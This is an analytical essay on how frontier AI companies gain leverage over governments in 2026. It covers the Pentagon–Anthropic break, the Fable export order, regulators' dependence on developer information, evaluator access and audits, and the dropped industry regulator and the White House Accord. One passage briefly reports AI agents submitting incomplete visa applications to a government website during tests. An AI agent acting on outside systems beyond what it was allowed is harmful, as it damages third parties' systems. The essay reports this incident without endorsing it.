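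The Pentagon won in Washington but did not get what it had originally asked for. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the work. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a $200 million contract matters less to it than the right to sell its best model. This helps explain why the company held out against the Pentagon but reached an agreement over Fable.

A government that can coerce a developer can weaken the developer's precautions as well as strengthen them. In the June dispute, the government wanted stronger safeguards against misuse, but in the February dispute it wanted a company to drop limits that the company considered necessary.

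### Whether a government defers or coerces

A government that depends on an AI model has reason both to stay on good terms with the model's developer and to bring the developer under control. As the Pentagon gave Claude more work, breaking with Anthropic would have become more disruptive, but Anthropic's ability to forbid some of that work also mattered more. The extent of a government's dependence is therefore not enough to predict whether it will accommodate a developer or try to control it.

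How quickly a government can replace a model probably matters more than how much it uses the model. Suppose a ministry wants a developer to accept a new requirement that is worth $200 million to the ministry, and the developer would rather leave than agree. Each month without a model costs the ministry $60 million. If finding a replacement takes six months, insisting would cost $360 million, so the ministry should not insist. If it takes two months, insisting would cost $120 million and be worthwhile. The break-even point is a little over three months. It would stay the same if the ministry used the model for twice as much work and both the monthly cost and the value of the requirement doubled.

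The Pentagon was in a good position by this measure. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the 180-day deadline let the department keep using Claude while it moved. If Claude had been the only model cleared for that work, Hegseth might have accepted Anthropic's two restrictions, or tried harder to compel the company to supply it without them. (A government can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, if one is good enough.)

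The government also needs a legal power it can use quickly. The Commerce Department could stop Fable with a letter because Congress had passed an export control law years earlier. A safety agency that needs a new statute has to persuade legislators first, which gives the developer time to lobby and warn users about what they would lose. A broad old law may therefore give officials more leverage than a carefully written new one, though it also gives the public less say in what officials demand.

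Coercion works better for stopping a company than for making it help. Officials can ban a model quickly, but they can't easily force researchers to do their best work on the next one or to report a problem nobody has asked about. A government that wants years of willing cooperation on testing therefore has more reason to accommodate the developer, even if it could shut the company down.

Foreign governments have fewer options. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch", a worry others had already raised about American cloud services. European regulators can ban a model, as Italy did, but they have no comparable power to make an American company supply one when the US government forbids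 it.

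## Knowledge that regulators need

American officials had the power to take Fable off the market in June 2026, but they relied on Amazon's researchers to find the flaw that worried them, and Anthropic disputed how much the flaw mattered. A regulator that can't settle such a dispute has to decide whom to believe. This gives the companies informational power, because they hold facts that the regulator can't easily check, and officials may give way simply because they accept a wrong figure. Informational power often works together with structural power, since a company that warns it would leave because of a rule is also making a claim about plans that the regulator can't see.

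### When officials believe a cost estimate

James (2018) combines the two ideas in a study of British banking reform between 2010 and 2013. He argues that firms gain influence by credibly signalling what a policy would cost, which leads officials to amend it. Officials can weaken this influence by setting up institutions to screen the claims. A firm's credibility also depends on how much the policy would really cost it and how badly past scandals have damaged its reputation.

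Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a proposed rule would be very expensive for a company. If the company would warn of high costs whether or not the warning was true, their estimate should stay at 30%. Now suppose officials can check some of the company's figures, so that a company facing a cheap rule would risk a false warning only a quarter of the time. In 200 similar cases, officials would hear 60 true warnings and 35 false ones, so a warning should raise their estimate to about 63%. Better checking discourages false warnings, but it also makes the remaining warnings more persuasive, including the false ones.

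The main British reform was ring-fencing, which put a bank's retail business into a separate subsidiary that couldn't trade most derivatives and securities. Banks had put the cost of radical reforms at £15 billion a year. *The politics of bank structural reform* (Howarth and James, 2020) describes how the government's Independent Commission on Banking tested such claims. Its 14 staff came mainly from the Treasury and the Bank of England. The commission issued two calls for evidence to avoid depending on the banks' figures, met individual banks in private and questioned senior executives in formal hearings. This let it rebut the industry's estimates directly.

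The banks also disagreed about the reform. HSBC and Standard Chartered publicly threatened to move their headquarters to Asia, but Lloyds, whose business would mostly fall inside the ring-fence, supported the reform from the start. When one bank calls a rule ruinous and another calls it acceptable, a regulator learns something about the rule's likely effects without seeing either bank's accounts.

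Parliament passed the reform in December 2013. James thinks his theory explains both why ring-fencing survived powerful opposition and why particular banks later won important concessions.

French and German leaders had also promised to restructure their banks, but they worked through existing committees and adopted much weaker rules. This suggests the commission mattered. But Howarth and James stress that French and German banks stayed united, while the Bank of England campaigned for the British reform, so expertise doesn't fully explain the difference. The commission could also borrow staff from institutions that had dealt with banks for decades, whereas no government has a comparable supply of people who have spent their careers examining frontier developers.

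### From problem to enforcement

A government that wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons first has to find out whether any model can do this. The developer can test a model during training and may use it internally for months before release, but an outsider without special access sees only the public version, with its safeguards switched on. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies may keep some dangerous systems entirely in-house, where tests of public products would not reveal them.

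The government then has to choose a safeguard. In a hypothetical case, a developer's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. A stricter setting stops 99% but refuses 4%. With 100 million harmless requests a day, the stricter setting would refuse three million more. The developer may also know of a third setting that its engineers haven't finished. A regulator who knows only about the first two can't tell whether 4% is a technical limit or the result of a small engineering budget.

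The cost of a safety requirement is even harder for regulators to check, because most of it may come from delay. The developer knows whether a month of extra testing would delay a launch or run alongside other work, and it has a reason to quote the higher estimate, which assumes a delay.

Once the rule is in force, the developer sees the attempts to break it. Its logs might show that someone got past the filter and that engineers fixed the gap two days later. The regulator learns about this only if the company, an employee or the attacker discloses it. The regulator also needs internal records to enforce the rule, because a published safety report can't show whether managers overruled the people who ran the tests.

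Governments, however, know some things that developers don't. They have classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and their scientists know which steps in making a weapon are difficult in practice. Developers may also misjudge their own models. Brundage et al. report that testing by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that companies then fixed before release. The companies probably hadn't known about all of these problems, since a company hiding them would have had little reason to invite the institutes in.

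### How a company's framework becomes law

A regulator who lacks these facts will find it hard to write detailed rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles and letting developers work out how to meet them. They assume that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to monitor compliance closely. They recommend that governments build expertise urgently and make the rules more specific over time.

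Laws such as California's SB 53 make developers' own safety commitments enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, which some had first written voluntarily. A company can still change its framework, but it has to publish any material change within 30 days and explain it.

The company still decides what its framework says. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 25% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. One has promised to delay any model that scores above 20%, while the other has promised to "consider appropriate measures". If both release their models, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

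Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes a similar criticism in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation. ARI calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. It accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise and should contribute to standards, but wants the government to write them.

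Company practice doesn't fully determine what the law covers. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered in company policies with those in legal texts. They judged that the EU's code of practice fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour, which company policies cover only in part. But companies partly address social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out. Lawmakers can therefore start from company practice and ask for more, as the EU did, or for less.

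### Who lets the testers in

Outside testing is the most direct way to check a developer's claims, but testers often need the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues reported that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, so they could send a model questions and read its answers. A few had early access, and a small but growing number of projects with government institutes allowed deeper access, for example to a model's written reasoning or the company's internal documents. Most assessments were done only once, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without giving the testers access again.

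The UK AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023, has no legal right to see a model before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies mainly on voluntary agreements. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. The reports could inform customers, but they came out after the models were on sale, too late to inform a public debate about whether to release them.

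Testers often have little time to evaluate a model. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate some models, after previously allowing several months. A tester with a week can run existing tests but will struggle to design new ones, and may miss abilities that appear only after someone has learned to use the model well.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how a private arrangement can work. METR had about four weeks with the model before its release in August 2025. It could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about the model's training that METR couldn't have answered by testing alone. But OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's public report. METR disclosed this condition, but readers still can't know what the report would have contained without it.

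In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. The four evaluators OpenAI named in November should be less dependent on launch timing, because their access starts during training. Engineers may also tell them about failed tests that were never documented.

These evaluators still need the company's invitation. An evaluator might soften harsh findings for fear of not being invited back, much as an official might soften a rule without being asked. A law could reduce this pressure by giving evaluators a fixed term and a right to publish, with an exception for dangerous details. The government can also use its own leverage to get access, as it did when Anthropic promised it early access and testing staff while Fable's return was at stake.

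### Where the researchers work

Regulators could rely less on developers if university researchers could answer the same questions, but industry has taken a growing share of the people and equipment. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had industry co-authors, up from 22% in 2000.

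Companies are much more dominant in building models than in publishing research. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, but universities remained the main source of highly cited research. University researchers can study open-weight models, design tests and find mistakes in a company's published work. But they can't repeat a frontier training run with a different method to see whether the model would have been safer.

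### What companies put in writing

If developers' main advantage were the large volume of technical material they supply, one might expect to see it in public comments to the US government. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this by studying the evidence that commenters cite. They found 40 federal proposals and requests for information that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response. These had received 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed mass campaigns, very short comments and other unsuitable material.

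They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its performance against comments labelled by hand. They then compared kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length and repeated submissions by the same organisation.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

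Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work either. Among 779 commenters, 56% cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory.

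They find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture AI regulation by controlling information. They also think the industry contradicts its own calls for evidence-based policy by citing so little evidence.

Counting citations can miss informational power, though. A developer may claim that a rule would delay its next model by six months and cite nothing, because the only evidence is in its own plans, where a regulator can't check it. The business category also covers far more than frontier developers, and a cited website might be a detailed technical report or an advertisement.

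The study also does not show which comments changed a rule. The earlier research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a company at length mainly to protect themselves in court.

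### Warnings and blueprints

Developers also influence policy by telling governments what to worry about. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

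One reading of AI companies' warnings that their own products may be dangerous is that they are disclosing something important. The companies see their systems first, and such a warning invites regulation and gives customers a reason to hesitate. On this reading, a government should welcome the warnings and worry about companies that say nothing.

Warnings about future AI systems may let developers set the terms of their own oversight. If the main danger lies in future systems that only a few companies understand, officials will turn to those companies for advice. They may also spend less time on harms that outsiders can already study. A warning about a very powerful product can also impress investors.

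The federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026 contains evidence for both readings. It would place real burdens on developers through mandatory government testing of the most capable models, annual independent audits, incident reports and enforceable penalties, and it opposes blanket protection from liability. But OpenAI also wants Congress to build on the state laws and then override state rules on the same frontier risks. CAISI would test models and recommend changes but could not block a release.

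| | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer publishes it and explains why remaining risks are acceptable | It must meet minimum standards that a federal regulator sets |
| Government testing | Mandatory once CAISI has the capacity | From the start, with inspection of safety practices |
| Power to stop a release | The developer decides | Officials can issue an emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless they go to court |
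| Outside auditor | The developer hires one every year | Government examiners at first, with accredited private verifiers later |
| Stricter state laws | Congress overrides them on frontier safety | States can go further |

OpenAI's proposal would also set a deadline for CAISI and let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI's only biology team needs 20 days for each model. If two developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes the second on day 40, when its developer may already have released it. A developer could also delay the work by answering questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline while CAISI waited for answers. Without a deadline, however, an underfunded agency could hold up every model indefinitely. OpenAI says Congress should fund CAISI properly before giving it this duty.

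Like OpenAI's proposal, ARI's treats the automation of AI research as a priority, and it would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on the subject. This weakens the claim that companies invented the concern about self-improvement for their own benefit, although ARI may have come to share it partly because of developers. The two proposals differ more clearly over who acts on the information, since ARI would give officials emergency power to halt development, a power OpenAI would withhold from CAISI.

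Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, offer a broader version of the second reading. They argue that companies use protective technologies to influence the law, and that the protective label makes this influence harder to notice. A company might avoid existing rules, for example, by training on synthetic data and claiming that privacy law no longer applies. Companies can also change what regulators ask for by presenting evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases as the way to make AI safe, which can steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

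The technologies may still protect people. A test that finds a dangerous ability is useful even if the company also hoped it would discourage a stricter law. Practices that began as voluntary have also become legal duties in California and the EU, which is evidence that they don't simply keep regulation away. Yew and Judge could answer that the industry still shaped those duties. That is plausible for SB 53, under which companies write the framework. Schuett and his co-authors would reply that detailed rules from an ill-informed regulator might have protected people less.

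How a company responds to outside checks is better evidence of its motives than its support for safety testing. A developer that wants good oversight should be willing to let others choose the tests and publish the results. A developer that supports testing only while it controls the choice of tests and the publication of results looks more like the companies Yew and Judge describe.

### Disclosure, audits and expert staff

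Mandatory disclosure helps only if companies expect to lose more by hiding the facts than by disclosing them. Suppose that news of an incident would cost a company $20 million in sales, and that the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering an incident the company hides. If the regulator discovers it, the company loses the sales anyway and pays a fine. The fine has to exceed $180 million before reporting the incident costs less, on average, than hiding it. If whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 80%, a fine above $5 million is enough.

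SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so on these numbers compliance would depend heavily on whistleblowers, bad publicity and the company's own scruples. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of global revenue, or $180 million for a company with revenue of $6 billion.

The law also has to specify which facts companies must report. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports on critical incidents involving deployed models, while ARI counts use inside the company as deployment. A serious incident during an internal research project could therefore be covered by ARI's proposal but not by OpenAI's. Disclosure can also leave a regulator with thousands of pages that its staff don't have time to read.

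Auditors can review some of this information for regulators. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor takes on trust. The first is roughly the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access to private information and covers more of the company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, an audit can catch many mistakes but can't rule out that a determined company is hiding something.

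The auditor also needs to be financially independent enough to displease the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI, because an auditor that loses one frontier developer has few other potential clients. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would hire its auditor. ARI would eventually have two accredited verifiers examine each area of risk, with the government choosing one of them.

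Brundage and colleagues nonetheless prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to retain specialist staff and keep up with the industry. Several contributors to their report may gain from this arrangement because they work for organisations that could do such audits. ARI wants the government to start as the examiner because it doesn't think a healthy market in auditing exists yet. It expects the first constraint to be examiners' time rather than their competence.

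Both remedies need some expertise inside government, because an official who can't judge an audit will depend on the auditor instead of the developer. The example of the British banking commission suggests that a small staff can make a difference if it knows which figures to question. Fourteen people couldn't inspect every model, but they could notice that a company had tested a model for only two days, or ask a rival whether a safeguard was too expensive.

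Proposals to pay for such a staff with money from the industry are themselves disputed. To help CAISI compete with developers for staff, OpenAI suggests faster hiring, competitive salaries and temporary postings for AI researchers. Temporary staff would bring recent knowledge of how developers work, but anyone planning to return to a developer in two years has a reason not to annoy that company.

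## How concentration, rivalry and speed change the leverage

A handful of firms dominate frontier AI and replace their products within months, which changes what officials have to fear from them. Someone who tests frontier models has perhaps five to ten American developers to choose from, whereas a bank examiner who falls out with one bank can look for work at hundreds of others. Lindblom and Block had whole economies in mind, with thousands of investors. Culpepper studied banks and carmakers, which were fewer but had sold much the same products for decades.

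### A handful of firms

Suppose a country expects $10 billion of investment, and each company has an independent 10% chance of cancelling its project because of a new safety rule. The expected loss is $1 billion however many companies there are. If 1,000 companies each plan a $10 million project, the actual loss will almost certainly be close to $1 billion. If five companies each plan a $2 billion project, there is a 59% chance that the country loses nothing and a 41% chance that it loses at least $2 billion.

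A cautious minister will find the second case, with five firms, more frightening. But she can also call all five chief executives, work out which of them is serious and offer that one something, which she couldn't do with 1,000 firms. With so few firms, each chief executive knows that the minister is watching, so the pressure can easily become a negotiation.

Companies can also act together more easily when there are few of them, as Stigler's argument about producers and consumers would suggest. American competition law generally lets rivals lobby together but treats agreements to limit output much more strictly. Plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Developers therefore run less legal risk by jointly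 opposing a safety rule than by agreeing to slow down.

On the other hand, a government can easily find and blame the firms when there are so few. During tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, who heads the Trump administration's AI task force, said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

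Supervision also takes fewer staff when there are fewer developers. The 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit would be far too few to supervise 1,000 developers, but with only six companies, the unit could assign six people to each.

Even when there are few developers, a government can replace one with another if they sell similar products, as the Pentagon did when it lined up OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. But it has no substitute if all the developers resist the same rule. Concentration should therefore give developers more leverage over rules that bind the whole industry than over orders aimed at one company.

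### Rivals with different interests

The developers don't all resist the same rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called for outside testing of frontier models before release, but disagreed about who should be in charge. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries as well as companies. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

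These companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, and critics fear that the rules would entrench them. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups. But a newcomer would lose the exemption once it built a model good enough to compete with his company's.

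Companies that publish open-weight models have a different worry. A reviewer might clear a closed model because its developer can monitor users and cut them off, but reject an open-weight model with identical abilities because nobody can monitor all its users or cut them off. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, would have reason to fear this even if the reviewer were fair.

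Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, so a slowdown in AI development would reduce its sales no matter which developer was ahead. It probably also prefers many strong customers, because three dominant ones could bargain harder over prices or follow Google in designing their own chips.

In British banking reform, disagreement among the banks helped the regulator, because Lloyds supported a rule that its rivals called ruinous. Disagreement among AI companies should also help officials who want a safety rule. But officials who don't want one can cite the companies that oppose it, and they don't need anyone's agreement to leave things as they are.

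### The regulator that Washington dropped

Hassabis set out his plan in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that polices Wall Street under government oversight. The new body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and it would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

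The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk of xAI called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Hassabis had spent months briefing officials and other developers, and wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

A similar plan had already failed in May, when President Trump postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have set up voluntary testing, with companies sharing models with the government up to 90 days before release. Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the White House adviser David Sacks had spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Standard reported that Sacks had begun to worry that officials might one day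 make the reviews mandatory. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor.

In June, Trump ordered a system of voluntary reviews after all. The objections in May delayed the policy by a few weeks and may also have changed its contents.

By late summer, the White House was considering two kinds of regulator, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one American film studios run. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, relays a Politico report that Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in an August call with Trump.

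In mid-September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had each told Trump they opposed the FINRA-style body, and that the administration had stopped developing it. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set* says the three feared it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Segye Ilbo's *‘AI 규제’ 막은 빅테크 3인방…젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득*, a Korean article on the same report, adds that they worried about who would sit on the body. Musk had praised the framework two months earlier, so he either changed his mind or never liked the details.

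On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

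| | Hassabis's proposal | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | One standards body, working with federal agencies | An auditor or evaluator that each company hires |
| Which tests | Common tests, some of them eventually hidden from developers | No common method, though the companies will meet to set standards |
| Review before release | Voluntary at first, then mandatory | None required |
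| Power to keep a model off the market | Yes, once review is mandatory | None |
| Controls during training | Not specified | Promised |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common method, which could matter as much as the lack of legal force. Two companies could both pass their audits after tests of very different difficulty. CNA reported that in December the companies promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for their board committees to meet by then. The statement CNA quotes doesn't specify what those standards will contain.

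The Accord does go further than Hassabis's plan by promising controls during training, when several of the summer's accidents happened. The administration may still adopt binding requirements. Clayton said in October that his task force was considering mandatory incident reports. The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law, as Crowell & Moring note, and Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

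### Fear of losing investment, or access to the president?

In the published accounts, the objections attributed to Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang are largely about their competitors. The accounts don't describe Trump expecting the companies to withdraw something, which would have been his reason for dropping the regulator if structural power were the cause.

The amounts of money at stake don't predict the outcome either. Google and Microsoft, whose leaders backed the plan, expected to spend up to $375 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with up to $145 billion for Meta. This comparison isn't decisive, because companies rarely threaten to leave a country for failing to regulate them, so an official worried about losing investment would listen mostly to the opponents. But showing that this worry affected the outcome would still require some evidence that officials expected Meta to build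 less, or Nvidia to sell less, under the new body.

Executives' personal access to the president explains more. Their phone calls and meetings with him came shortly before both reversals and let them bypass officials who wanted stronger oversight, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to NDTV Profit, officials told AI executives that it was hard to reach an agreement because chief executives kept contacting Trump to object. This is lobbying, and therefore instrumental power, but few companies could get this kind of access however much they spent.

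Trump's own views may explain even more. One person familiar with the May decision told Axios that he "just hates regulation". The executives may have been urging him to do what he already wanted, and might have failed with a president who wanted a regulator. The accounts also rely on unnamed people, and officials who lose an argument have a reason to blame a phone call. Musk denied stopping the May order and said he still didn't know what was in it.

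Access and structural power overlap, since a president takes a call from the head of Nvidia partly because of what Nvidia makes. The new Democratic Congress can help separate them in 2027, because its members depend on the same companies but are less friendly with the people who run them. If its committees also back away from binding reviews and cite lost investment, structural power will look more important than it did in September. If Congress passes a bill and Trump vetoes it, his own views and executives' access to him will look more important.

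### Three days for an order, five years for a law

Governments are not always slower than AI companies:

| Measure | Starting point | Finished or in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cutting foreigners off from Fable | Fable's release, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| Federal framework for voluntary tests | Trump's order, June 2026 | 1 August 2026 | Two months at most |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | About a year |
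| EU power to enforce duties on general-purpose models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2026 | Over five years |

The federal framework met its deadline, according to Semafor, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't seen its details on the day officials were due to brief them. The EU took much longer, partly because it was writing a law for 27 countries. The law's first draft also predated ChatGPT, so legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models halfway through.

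A developer's lead can be much shorter than any of these except the Fable order. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new flagship models within about three weeks in November and December 2025. Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, and OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for selected partners by the end of that month.

This makes a delay expensive for a developer if its rivals don't have to wait. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million a day while it has the best model, and expects to lead for 90 days. If it alone must wait 30 days for a review, it loses $300 million. If every developer must wait 30 days, their models come out in the same order and at the same intervals, so the company still leads for 90 days. A developer that would fight a rule aimed at itself might therefore accept the same rule for everyone. That may help explain why three rivals asked for testing before release.

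Open-weight models limit how long any restriction on a closed model can work. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the two figures shows how much the estimated lag depends on the period and method. The lag may also have changed since then.

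If the lag is between three and seven months, a government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model and takes a year to write a rule will be too late to keep that ability from reaching the public. It could still use those months to warn hospitals and banks to fix their software. For a rule to be in time, it has to name the abilities that matter before any model has them, or let a regulator update the list. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about once a quarter at first.

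The short lag also reduces what a government loses if a developer withdraws. On these estimates, a ministry that lost access to its closed model could run an open-weight one and be some months behind. The developer's threat to withdraw would be strongest where those months matter most, for instance in finding software flaws before an attacker does.

### Does speed help the industry?

Speed mostly weakens an individual company's leverage, since a rival may offer something better by the time an official has to choose. But officials may give the whole industry more freedom because they fear slowing it down. If so, governments will probably be more willing to act against one developer than to adopt rules for all of them. The Trump administration fits this pattern. It took Anthropic's best model off the market for 18 days and barred the company from Pentagon work, but it has not adopted a binding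 testing rule for the industry.

There are other explanations, though. Existing law let the administration act against Anthropic by letter, while mandatory tests for every developer would probably need a statute. A president who dislikes regulation in general may also enjoy using his power over a particular company.

Legislation can move forward in Congress within months. A bill about data centres' electricity costs was introduced on 18 June 2026. By mid-September, it had cleared a House committee 52–0 and was scheduled for a floor vote (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The committee's version was easier to support because it only required state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the infrastructure they need. Still, Congress moved quickly on a subject that voters could connect with their own electricity bills. Meanwhile, the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, was saying on television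 that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility.

Rapid progress can also be an argument for regulating sooner. If models improve every few months, a rule that arrives a year late misses several generations of them. Officials who fear that regulation will come too late to stop a dangerous model have as much reason to hurry as those who fear falling behind another country have to wait.

### The argument from competition with China

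When Trump explained the postponement in May, he said that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". He was describing a loss from slower progress rather than from companies leaving, so he could worry about it even if every American developer were happy to comply. The China argument is therefore a separate source of leverage from the threat to invest elsewhere, although companies can use it in much the same way.

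Its strength depends on how a rule slows companies down. A 30-day review before release would delay each American model's release by up to 30 days. The delay wouldn't keep growing, because developers could train the next model during the review. With a seven-month lead, the United States would still be six months ahead in released models. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would be more serious, because the country would lose 1.2 months of progress every year. Even then, a seven-month lead would last almost six years if Chinese developers kept their current pace, and they might slow down too, because they learn from American models.

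These calculations assume that a month's lead is always equally valuable. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research a great deal, a month could matter much more than it does now. Officials who expect this have more reason to worry about small delays, but also to insist on tests.

Many safety rules would hardly slow development. Publishing a framework or reporting an accident takes some staff time but doesn't delay a training run. Trump cited China as a reason to postpone the May order even though it was voluntary. He may have feared, as Sacks did, that it would lead to something stricter, but the order itself posed little danger to the American lead.

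Rivalry with China can also lead to stricter rules. TechCentral.ie describes a group of "AI hawks" in the administration, including Pete Hegseth, who want to do everything possible to keep the technology from reaching China. Requiring developers to protect their models' weights from theft would be an expensive safety rule, but it would serve that aim. Export controls have already cost Nvidia sales for the same reason, which suggests that officials are sometimes willing to burden companies that compete with China.

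The argument also assumes that Chinese developers face no comparable rules. China has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023, though these focus heavily on political content. TechCentral points out that Hassabis doesn't explain how an American standards body would compel a Chinese developer to submit a model. Such a body could still deny an untested model legal access to the American market, but this would be less effective against an open-weight model, which Americans could download anyway. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, favours open-weight models, and its founder argues that broad access makes AI more secure.

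If competition with China were the decisive reason for avoiding regulation, an agreement with China should make regulation easier. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* links to the site's report that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for AI safety measures. Trump nevertheless chose a voluntary accord. An agreement in principle gives neither side much assurance, so he may have been waiting for commitments he could verify. But if China accepted verifiable limits and Washington still refused to adopt any, it would be hard to blame competition for the refusal.

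### Which parts of the older theory survive

Two conditions of the older theory still hold. Private companies control much of what governments want, and officials act on the losses they expect, whether or not those losses would occur. But frontier AI largely lacks the automatic signal that the theory describes, which comes from thousands of separate decisions. Executives can explain their objections to a president in person, and they may disagree with each other.

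Culpepper's claim about salience seems to hold for particular decisions but not for AI safety as a whole. The news covered AI safety heavily in September 2026, and the companies that opposed a regulator still got their way. But most of the public argument was about extinction and whether to slow down. The choice between two kinds of regulator got much less attention, and the public learned of Zuckerberg's August call only in September.

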